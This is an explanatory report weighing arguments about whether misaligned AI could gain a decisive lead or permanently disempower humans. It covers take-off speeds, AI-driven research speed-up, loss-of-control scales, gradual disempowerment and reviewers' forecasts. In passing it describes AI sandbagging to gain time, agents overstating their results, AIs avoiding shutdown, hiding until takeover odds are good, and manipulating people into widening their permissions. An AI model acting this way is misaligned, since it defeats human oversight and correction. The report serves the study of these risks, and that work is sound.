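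Filan argued that if humans find it very hard to give an AI the goals they want, a misaligned AI might find it just as hard to give its successors the goals it wants. Lifland partly agreed, and in the scenario the AI deliberately underperforms to gain time to work on the problem. But he guessed that the AI would put at least a thousand times as much thought into it as human researchers had, after adjusting for quality. Passing on existing goals might also be easier than instilling new ones. If he is wrong, a misaligned AI would have good reason not to build anything stronger than itself, which would make a runaway lead less likely.

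### The kinds of take-off this view needs

This view needs only some of the five kinds of take-off that Carlsmith distinguishes.

| Kind of take-off | What it means | Does this view need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI goes from a lower level of capability to a much higher and riskier one very rapidly | Yes, in that others must not have time to catch up or respond |
| Discontinuous | The change is much faster than past trends would have predicted | No, though Soares expects jumps in what systems can do |
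| Concentrated | One actor or group, possibly an AI itself, ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else | Yes, and a decisive strategic advantage is an extreme case |
| Intelligence explosion | AI speeds up AI progress so much that capability grows explosively, at least for a while | *AI 2027* relies on it, but Soares doesn't |
| Recursive self-improvement | One AI system improves itself, then uses its better abilities to do so again and again | No, though Soares thinks it could quickly make an escaped AI more dangerous |

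A take-off can be fast without AI doing any of the research. Bostrom's example is a "hardware overhang", in which plenty of computing power is already available when somebody finds the right software. Even when AI does contribute to AI research, the feedback loop can slow down instead of accelerating. Soares thinks that this contribution might determine whether the final stage lasts three months or three years, but that humanity's chances depend much more on how well it has prepared by then.

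Fast AI progress can give one system a large lead even without a sudden jump in capability. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 forecast update cites an estimate that China's best models are about seven months behind the leading American ones. If both sides follow the same path and some measure of capability doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 1.5 times as capable. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 128 times as capable, although the follower would be no further behind in time. The follower might shrink the gap by stealing the leader's model, as China does in *AI 2027*. Even a 128-fold lead on that measure might not be decisive if turning it into real-world power took years of building.

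### Evidence on AI speeding up AI research

In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. AISI calls the loop "recursive self-improvement" once no human has to intervene, a broader use of the term than Carlsmith's. It thinks progress could slow down as well as speed up.

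Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, people supervised the work, and the figure doesn't measure how much faster research became.

Amdahl's law shows why these could differ. If AI did a share *p* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is only about 1.35 times at 26%, but 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The tasks that AI can't do therefore limit the overall speedup, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The formula also gives some support to people who expect sudden acceleration, because a steady rise in automation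 would have its largest effects near the end, provided computing power and slow experiments don't become the next bottleneck.

Anthropic's rivals may be automating their research just as quickly, so none of this shows that Anthropic is pulling away from them. Outsiders might struggle to tell if it were. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

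*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is better evidence for a feedback loop than Claude's share of the work, because it concerns the speed of progress itself. But a doubling is far short of an intelligence explosion, and the finding is about Anthropic's pace rather than its lead over other developers.

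AI does much worse when it has to invent something by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the human technique. Their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the technique.

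The result is evidence that these models could not carry on AI research without people. It is less useful for predicting when that will change, because it covers a single invention and because Soares would expect a jump from 15% to 100% in one generation of models. It also does not rule out a large speed-up from AI that does the engineering while people supply the ideas.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their forecasts several times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model had. A few months later, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 up to mid-2028. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put the world several months ahead of the scenario,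 but he is comparing only the acceleration of research, while the project's figure combines several measures.

The project's mid-2026 forecast also depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies. He assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that full automation arrives when coding is 20 times as fast. Full automation would then take about 21 months. It would take about 13 months starting from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, and nearly four years starting from his rough lower bound of 1.04 times.

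A decisive lead depends more on what happens after coding is automated, and the authors have become somewhat less confident that take-off from that point would be very fast. Their model now includes the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest take-offs less likely. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, compared with about one in the scenario, and he gave roughly a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten.

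## The view that AI power-seeking would stay limited, fail or be reversed

Even if no AI gets far ahead of the rest, misaligned systems could do enormous damage, but they wouldn't necessarily end up in control. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 leaves 60% for worlds in which AI systems seek power and cause a trillion dollars of damage but don't permanently disempower nearly everyone. He doesn't say how the 60% divides between outcomes as different as people switching the systems off within a week and people living for decades alongside a hostile AI they can't remove.

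### Five outcomes short of disempowerment

The power an AI gains can vary in how far it extends and how long it lasts. The table shows five possible outcomes. The examples are invented, though the last one builds on Carlsmith's suggestion that an AI might hold weapons too dangerous to fight over.

| Outcome | Example | Could it come with $1 trillion of damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | An AI that handles a company's payments tries to send money to an account of its own; the bank blocks the transfer and the company shuts the AI down | Only if the attempt is very destructive or there are a great many of them |
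| Local gain | An AI secretly runs a shipping company through managers who think their orders come from the owner | Unlikely for an ordinary firm, but possible for a firm or network that whole industries depend on |
| Partial gain across society | Misaligned systems control much of the lending, advertising and electricity supply in many countries, while people still control the governments, courts and armies | Yes, easily |
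| Gain later reversed | AI systems seize a continent's ports and power stations, and engineers take them back two years later by replacing every computer in them | Yes, and the repairs might cost as much as the seizure |
| Lasting but bounded share | An AI has weapons so destructive that nobody will fight it; governments let it keep an island and some power stations, and it stays there | Yes, especially before the two sides reach a settlement |

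Premise 4 concerns the total damage from all misaligned systems, so small incidents can add up. Ten thousand failed attempts that cost $100 million each would total a trillion dollars, even if no AI gained anything. This would show that misalignment was very common, but humans would probably be in a much better position than if one successful attempt had done all the damage.

Power-seeking comes in degrees. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* concentrates on attempts to take over the world but also lists milder forms, such as interfering with shutdown, deceiving people or escaping from a developer's computers. An AI could do any of these without wanting to control the world.

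*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a similar scale for "loss of control". It rates each case by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A *deviation* is fairly easy to contain and does too little economic damage to count as a national-level event in the US government's risk assessment. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as with human extinction.

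*Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains why it is useful to describe loss of control in degrees. Earlier writers mostly treated control of an AI as all or nothing, so on a loose definition, a chatbot that gets around one of its safety rules is already out of control.

The Apollo scale has no obvious place for a lasting but bounded share of power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, and strict loss of control as high in both. If an AI controlled an island for a century, the loss of control would be very persistent, but most people might hardly notice it. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. As a result, the scale doesn't clearly cover a world where everyone survives but has no power.

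### Disasters that left humans in charge

Humanity has survived losses of around a trillion dollars before, which is one reason to expect a limited outcome. Carlsmith lists Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion in 2021 dollars), the far costlier Covid-19 pandemic, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident (about $770 billion). A trillion dollars is about 1.3 times the cost of Chernobyl. The Soviet Union collapsed five years after Chernobyl, for many reasons, but power passed to other people.

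However, a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, which none of these disasters did. Cost is also a poor measure of power, since an AI might gain nothing by destroying a trillion dollars' worth of buildings. To judge how likely the problem is to grow, people would need to know what the systems had gained and whether they still had it.

Wars are a closer comparison, because both sides have plans. Conquerors have often taken whole countries and sometimes kept them for centuries, but nobody has conquered the world. This record is less reassuring than that of natural disasters, though it still suggests that most attempts to gain power stop well short of global control. But human conquerors have always needed soldiers and officials, who could desert or change sides. An AI with automated factories and weapons would need far fewer people.

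Timing also matters, since Carlsmith was most hopeful about a slow take-off. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online post of his draft, replied that it wasn't plausible that the damage would stay limited if all of this happened by 2035.

Carlsmith also had a more general doubt about his argument. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He added that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it. These are good reasons to be less confident in the whole argument, but they are weaker reasons to doubt premise 5, because if the first four premises had come true, much of what makes the story sound unlikely would already have happened.

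### Physical and institutional bottlenecks

Most of the routes to power that Carlsmith lists require time, equipment or people's cooperation. There are also limits on how fast an AI could remove its own weaknesses. Carlsmith notes that if training the AI took an enormous amount of computing power, training a better version might take even more. And some work takes a long time however intelligent the planner is. A drug trial, for example, can't finish before the patients have had time to respond.

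These limits slow an AI down, but they don't necessarily stop it. Suppose misaligned systems control 0.1% of the world's industry and their share keeps doubling. After nine doublings, they will control about half. This takes nine months if the share doubles every month and nine years if it doubles every year. The slower rate gives people more than eight extra years to respond, which could easily be enough, but if they do nothing, the systems will still reach half.

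Institutions can also limit what an AI is able to do. Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI's *affordances*, which are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, from its *permissions*, which determine how it may use them. For example, a payroll AI might have access to a company's banking software but need two employees to approve every transfer above $10,000. Under the "principle of least privilege", a company gives each system only the permissions its task requires, which limits the damage from a misaligned AI even if nobody has noticed that it is misaligned.

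Stix and colleagues are not very optimistic that these limits will last. They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI systems more important roles and wider permissions, and they warn that very advanced systems might manipulate people into granting more. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could get everything they need to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. People would then have to prevent loss of control indefinitely, through testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

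They consider it highly likely that society would face a loss-of-control threat at some point. But society could face such a threat and still keep control, and they give no probabilities for particular scenarios. Their argument is better evidence that containment would take continued work than that it would fail.

### What humans have besides intelligence

The philosopher Ben Levinstein, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted more discussion of advantages humans might have besides intelligence. One such advantage is that people own nearly everything, and courts, banks and armies are used to following their instructions. People also number more than eight billion, live across most of the planet, and can survive without computers or electricity, though many would die. An AI needs chips, power and cooling, and for now it depends on people for all of these.

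Carlsmith expects that people would also have AI tools that don't pursue goals, specialised systems that don't plan far ahead, and other systems that behave well in at least some situations. A misaligned AI that is cleverer than any human might therefore still lose to a large group of humans with good tools.

Carlsmith agrees that the world's infrastructure mostly suits humans, but thinks AI systems might also have advantages in a war. A country can deter a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's cities, but an AI might have no "return address" to threaten. It could keep backup copies of itself, biological weapons wouldn't infect it, and it might survive in conditions that would kill people. How much these advantages would help depends largely on whether the AI still needs humans to keep its machines running.

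Levinstein also thought Carlsmith should pay more attention to the possibility that people will give AI systems power voluntarily, which makes the human advantages look less secure. Owning a power station is an advantage only while the owner can decide what happens there. If people let AI systems run their companies and armies, and forget how to do the work themselves, they will have given up many of their advantages before any conflict begins.

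Levinstein also pointed out that humans aren't especially power-seeking, although they are the most intelligent agents we know. This is some evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to rule. But when a few people want to rule the world, billions of others can oppose them, whereas copies of one AI model might all seek power.

### Resilience and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society can adapt to AI as it has to other technologies. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed society, and they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They also attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence, so better AI could make people more powerful too.

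They expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly because companies have to turn new capabilities into products, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides about the essay, Narayanan puts the timescale at decades.

Slow adoption would be a good reason to doubt premise 5. If AI systems controlled few ports, power stations or weapons when they started to seek power, they would have to take these from people still using them. Carlsmith's argument about many misaligned systems is most convincing when those systems already drive and control most growth, and slow adoption would delay that.

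But slow adoption doesn't hold back someone who is deliberately causing harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI's dangers were abnormal, partly because even its developers don't know what dangerous abilities will emerge. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They said it depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how resilient society is.

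*Resilience* means putting defences throughout society instead of relying on a single barrier like keeping dangerous models away from criminals. For example, a hospital with offline backups can keep treating patients after an attack on its computers, whoever the attacker is. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to control AI through audits, monitoring, limited permissions and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when something goes wrong. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading when prices fall too fast.

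These defences would help against a misaligned AI as well as a human criminal, but much less if the AI were running them. Not all of them exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and they blame this partly on the US federal government being slow to adapt. In his slides, Narayanan is more optimistic and describes preparations for catastrophic risks as unfinished but on track. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor say they never meant to make adapting to AI sound easy, and that ideally the title would have been "AI as Technology".

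*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario as their median outcome. This makes their disagreement with Carlsmith smaller than it looks, because he gives premise 5 a 40% probability and so also thinks humans will more likely than not keep some power. Narayanan and Kapoor do disagree with much of the argument before premise 5. A world in which misaligned AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage is far from their median scenario, and the defences they recommend would either not exist in that world or have failed at least once.

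### Seeking some power and seeking all of it

Thorstad thinks the usual argument moves too quickly from the fact that power is useful to the conclusion that AI systems would take all of it.

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as money and influence, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.
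- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** these agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

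Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent moving between states of the world, each with its own reward. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can get from now on if it makes the best choices. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The average is over all the rewards the states might have, weighted by how likely they are.

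Suppose each state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, independently of the others. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so the formula gives it a power of 0.5. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 0.75, because at least one of them is worth 1 in three cases out of four. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options usually give an agent at least as much power, and that moving towards more options is usually the best choice. An agent would therefore often do best by avoiding shutdown.

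The formula doesn't include other agents, so an agent can gain power in this sense without humans losing any. In Bales's terms, this is power-to rather than power-over. Thorstad points out that an agent might want such power to help humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that agents which care enough about the distant future would gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it.

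Thorstad also doubts that counting options predicts behaviour well. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. With ten such states, the agent's power in the example above would be 0.999, so most agents should choose Dreamland over the room. If they would, designers could easily make them harmless. If a sensible agent would instead realise that one kind of sheep-counting is much like another, then the number of options does not reliably predict what it would do.

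Even the word "most" in the theorems may mislead people, because Turner and colleagues count the ways of rearranging an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, and training doesn't make all of these equally likely. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think it was mere luck that he didn't end up with the opposite preference.

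These are strong objections to using the theorems as proof that AI will disempower humanity. But most of them concern whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways, and premise 4 already grants that some would. The remaining objection is that those systems might seek only limited power. For example, an AI that breaks into a payment network to get more computing power might not seek anything else, and it might stop if the next step required killing people.

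The best reply is that premise 5 only requires humans to lose power in aggregate. If a thousand systems each wanted 0.1% of the world's resources and all of them succeeded, nothing would be left for people, even if no system wanted to disempower humanity. Land and energy on Earth are limited, so if AI systems had enough power to achieve their own goals, humans would eventually have less. However, nearly all of the thousand systems would have to be misaligned and succeed, which is much harder to establish than that one AI would rob a bank.

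In his review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad was also sceptical that disempowerment would be permanent. The theorems show that an agent has a reason to keep its options open, but not that it could do so for ever against people who wanted their power back.

### What failed attempts would show

A long record of failed attempts by AI systems to gain power would not be strong evidence that AI power-seeking will stay limited. Systems that are good at strategy would tend to wait for a better chance, so the failures people see would come mostly from systems that are worse at it.

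Suppose 100 weak systems try to seize power at the first opportunity and 95 fail, while ten stronger systems wait until each has a 90% chance of success. Before the stronger systems act, the observed failure rate is 95%, but about nine of the ten will succeed. Carlsmith thinks a period of open failures could be very short or never happen, because the understanding that makes an AI want power may be closely related to the understanding that helps it avoid getting caught.

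This is a good reason not to predict what strong systems will do from the failures of weak ones, but it doesn't show that strong systems will succeed. A system that waits for a safe opportunity may never get one. If people keep improving their defences, the system might work for them for decades without trying to seize power. Defences can therefore limit power-seeking by discouraging attempts as well as defeating them.

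If AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, people would need to find out why the systems had acted when they did, because systems with different reasons could do the same amount of damage. Systems that had misjudged their chances might be weak enough to contain. Systems that had correctly expected to keep what they took would be much more dangerous. Others might have known that they would probably fail, but acted because they expected people to replace them soon anyway and had little to lose.

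AI systems might accept a lasting but limited share of power, much as people with conflicting goals live together under laws because most of them do better by following the rules than by fighting. But this depends on each side having something to lose by breaking the arrangement. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to rely on AI systems having strategic reasons to be nice if they were much more powerful than humans.

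In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland worries that Carlsmith's focus on avoiding catastrophe leads people to underestimate the risk, because avoiding a catastrophe is different from reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely. If a stand-off with an AI had a 2% chance each year of ending in total loss, total loss would be more likely than not within 35 years, though the risk might fall as people learned to manage it. Carlsmith's premises also only cover the period up to 2070, so if AI systems gained partial control in 2065 and complete control in 2075, that would count towards his 60%.

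## The view that humans could lose power without any AI seizing it

Even if every AI that tried to seize power failed, humans could still lose power by giving it away. Levinstein raised this possibility when he asked Carlsmith to pay more attention to voluntary handovers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops it into a full argument that AI could leave humans permanently without influence even if it improved steadily and made no coordinated attempt to gain power.

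Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without people. They think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook, because every society so far has depended on people. AI that did people's work better and more cheaply would end that dependence.

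### What people provide now

In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyer earns money by working too. If AI did the work instead, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved on to others, but AI might be able to do the new tasks as well.

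This could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Students may not spend years learning a profession if they expect AI to take it over, which would make employers need AI even more. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for things like land and energy.

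Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. If taxes on people's wages and spending provided 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike that stopped these payments for a month would cost it nearly 7% of its annual revenue. If they provided only 5%, the same strike would cost it about 0.4%. A government with an obedient automated army would also no longer have to worry that its soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue while AI systems wrote the laws, advised the politicians who voted on them and ran the offices that carried them out.

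The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful they can be, because a movement that ruins its followers tends to lose them. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies would then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows that AI systems can easily reproduce a cultural pattern, but it did little harm, and people did most of the spreading.

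### How one loss could cause others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can do harm as well as keep each system in check. Governments can regulate companies and public opinion can influence governments, but companies can also influence both. Tobacco companies used their money to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

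Attempts to fix one system can worsen problems in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can live without wages. But they then depend for food and housing on a government that no longer relies on their work. If the government also protects them from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more control over the government would help with both problems, unless AI had already changed what voters wanted.

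This shows only that the usual safeguards could fail together. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, saw no reason why the three systems wouldn't reinforce each other to people's benefit, since they start out serving people fairly well. For example, if voters still have real power when wages begin to fall, they can demand a share of companies as well as an income. The argument therefore depends a lot on whether people lose one kind of influence before they use it to protect the others.

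### Losing control without anyone gaining it

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe influence that passes from humans to AI systems. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that humans can lose control even if no AI gains it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could be in control without controlling every AI, as long as they could still get what they cared about, such as food, friendship and good services.

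They think this takes four things:

- People must be able to choose goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of any system they rely on must have sufficiently compatible goals.

AI could damage any of these even if it had no goals of its own. For example, if many companies used AI to order food for supermarkets, the programs could react to each other's orders so quickly that managers couldn't tell which shortages were real. No AI would have taken over the food supply, and the managers would still have a goal and the authority to pursue it, but they would have lost the information they need.

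Chin and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of loss is possible with AI far below superintelligence, and has been for a long time. It also comes in degrees, and people can lose control of small matters while keeping control of more important ones. Their definition therefore covers much that nobody would call human disempowerment, but it does show that humans could lose power even if no AI has taken it.

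### Whether this would satisfy premise 5

In premise 5, "some of this power-seeking" grows until it disempowers nearly everyone, and "this" refers to the misaligned power-seeking in premise 4. Humans losing power through some other cause would not make the premise true.

Carlsmith confirms this in his later work, where he counts voluntary transfers of power as a loss of control only if somebody manipulated or coerced people into making them. He says voluntary transfers can still be bad, but he thinks discussions of alignment have often confused two problems: how to stop AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways, and how to make sure things go well if they have power for other reasons.

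One reader asked Carlsmith about a future in which humans thrive, but AI systems with strange goals are equal citizens, can hold office, and lawfully acquire most of the wealth and political power. This would fall outside Carlsmith's definition if the systems never did anything their designers or users hadn't intended, however little influence humans had left.

The Open Philanthropy review describes an edge case in which humans lose power through a long series of voluntary trades with AI systems. It isn't clear whether this should count as misaligned power-seeking. Both sides might have intended each sale, but hardly anyone intended the overall result, and the systems' objectives might be part of the reason they kept buying.

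These invented cases show how humans could lose power with different premises true.

| Case in which humans permanently lose power | Premise 4 | Premise 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People gradually hand companies and governments to obedient AI systems, until they can no longer take them back | False | False |
| Misaligned systems cause $1 trillion of damage and people defeat them, but later lose their influence to obedient systems | True | False |
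| People hand over most of the economy, then some of the systems refuse to return it and take the rest | True if the damage is large enough | True |
| AI systems acquire nearly everything through trades that people would reject on reflection | Unclear | Unclear |

In the first two cases, humanity could suffer the catastrophe that Carlsmith's argument warns about even though the argument had failed, so refuting premise 4 or 5 wouldn't show that humans will keep their power. Carlsmith's 5% doesn't include these cases. Neither does the percentage point or two he would add for other catastrophes, since those also involve power-seeking. If someone accepted his 5% and thought that, without such a catastrophe, there was a 10% chance of an equally bad gradual loss, their total would be 14.5%.

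In the third case, gradual disempowerment could make premise 5 much more likely to hold, because people would already have given up many of their advantages over a misaligned AI. The handover itself wouldn't satisfy the premise.

### Ownership, votes and aligned advisers

Davidson accepts that wages might disappear, but points out that humans would still own the companies, land and computers. Competition wouldn't force them to give these up, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus. He expects wealth to become extremely concentrated, but among humans. By Carlsmith's definition, this wouldn't count as disempowerment by AI, even if most people lost nearly everything.

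In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit wrote that property is secure only while the state enforces it, and that it is hard to keep a stake in an economy that is changing radically. He and his colleagues mention in their paper the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but as another commenter pointed out, people who lose their savings today can usually still work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Even if the state were no more likely to fail its citizens than it is now, a failure would do much more harm.

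Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose their power if their AI systems were aligned. There are perhaps a few dozen of these people, and truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them coordinate. Kulveit doubts that their formal power would remain real. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in it. Government AI might similarly serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge.

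A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power so peacefully. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. This makes the example look more like an ordinary seizure of power. Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't notice that the AI was ignoring them and change its goals.

Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks people with money will decide which ideas find an audience. Kulveit says this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example is Elon Musk, who he says picks up ideas from anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money. But as Davidson replied, humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture, and Musk has remained extremely powerful.

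Davidson constructed a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, using AI systems that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. To keep up, people have to use systems that give them a little of what they want and spend over 99% of the resources on the systems' own worthless projects. People adopt ideologies that justify this, and companies sell them AI that flatters them instead of telling them what they are losing. Davidson still thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely, because radical cultural change often happens as older generations die off, which he doesn't expect here. He also doubts that AI would stay only partly aligned, since people could put millions of AI researchers to work on the problem, though he admits it might be too hard even for them.

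He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. If the chance of a misalignment catastrophe were 5%, the chance of these scenarios would be around 0.5%. Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if AI does what its users and developers want, and doubts that humans would survive it for long.

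Davidson's objections are strongest when people have AI systems they can trust. Someone who has reached premise 5 has already granted that such systems are hard to build. Human owners and politicians could still have some reliable AI advisers then, but they couldn't count on having them.

### Resistance and measurement

The slow pace of gradual disempowerment gives people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that would worsen the problem but not feedback that would limit it. He expects AI to provoke political movements, counter-movements and serious conflict, perhaps before the most capable systems exist, because people will act on what they expect AI to do. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but conflict could also push governments to automate their armies and police faster. Kulveit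 and colleagues do discuss regulation and cultural resistance, but they worry that countries that limited AI would fall behind those that didn't.

Resistance is also easier if people can see what they are losing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might go undetected until people had already given up their authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose several metrics, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends without supervision, and the share of popular culture it produces.

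*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment of individuals in real AI use. For example, someone who relies on a chatbot might come to believe something false about their life or adopt values that aren't really theirs. The study treats this as less permanent and structural than the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People could keep their own judgement and still have no influence over the economy, so even a very low rate of individual harm wouldn't rule out that kind of loss.

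Economic statistics would have a similar problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules, so dependence on AI doesn't necessarily mean disempowerment. A hospital might let AI schedule every operation, but its managers would still be in charge if they could change the priorities or replace the system. Someone would have to test this by having the managers try.

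## How reviewers and forecasters rated the two steps

Readers of Carlsmith's case for premise 5 have given the premise probabilities ranging from well under 1% to 95%. Many of these probabilities come from reviews that Open Philanthropy requested of his report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve public reviews, ten by named people and two by anonymous reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public.

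An average of the reviewers' answers is weak evidence of what experts in general believe, because the reviewers aren't a random sample of experts. Open Philanthropy approached some of them because it expected them to have well-developed disagreements with the report, in either direction. It chose others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, and a few came through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. It didn't prioritize mainstream machine learning researchers.

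The numbers are also rough. Open Philanthropy asked only for "a loose sense" of how likely each claim was, and suggested thinking about bets. For example, your probability for a claim is below 10% if you would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on 1 than when the claim turns out to be true.

### The reviewers' answers

The table shows the reviewers' probabilities for the last three premises, each assuming that the earlier premises are true. The fifth column is the product of the probabilities for premises 4 and 5. Among the reviewers, Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace are philosophers, and Leopold Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI.

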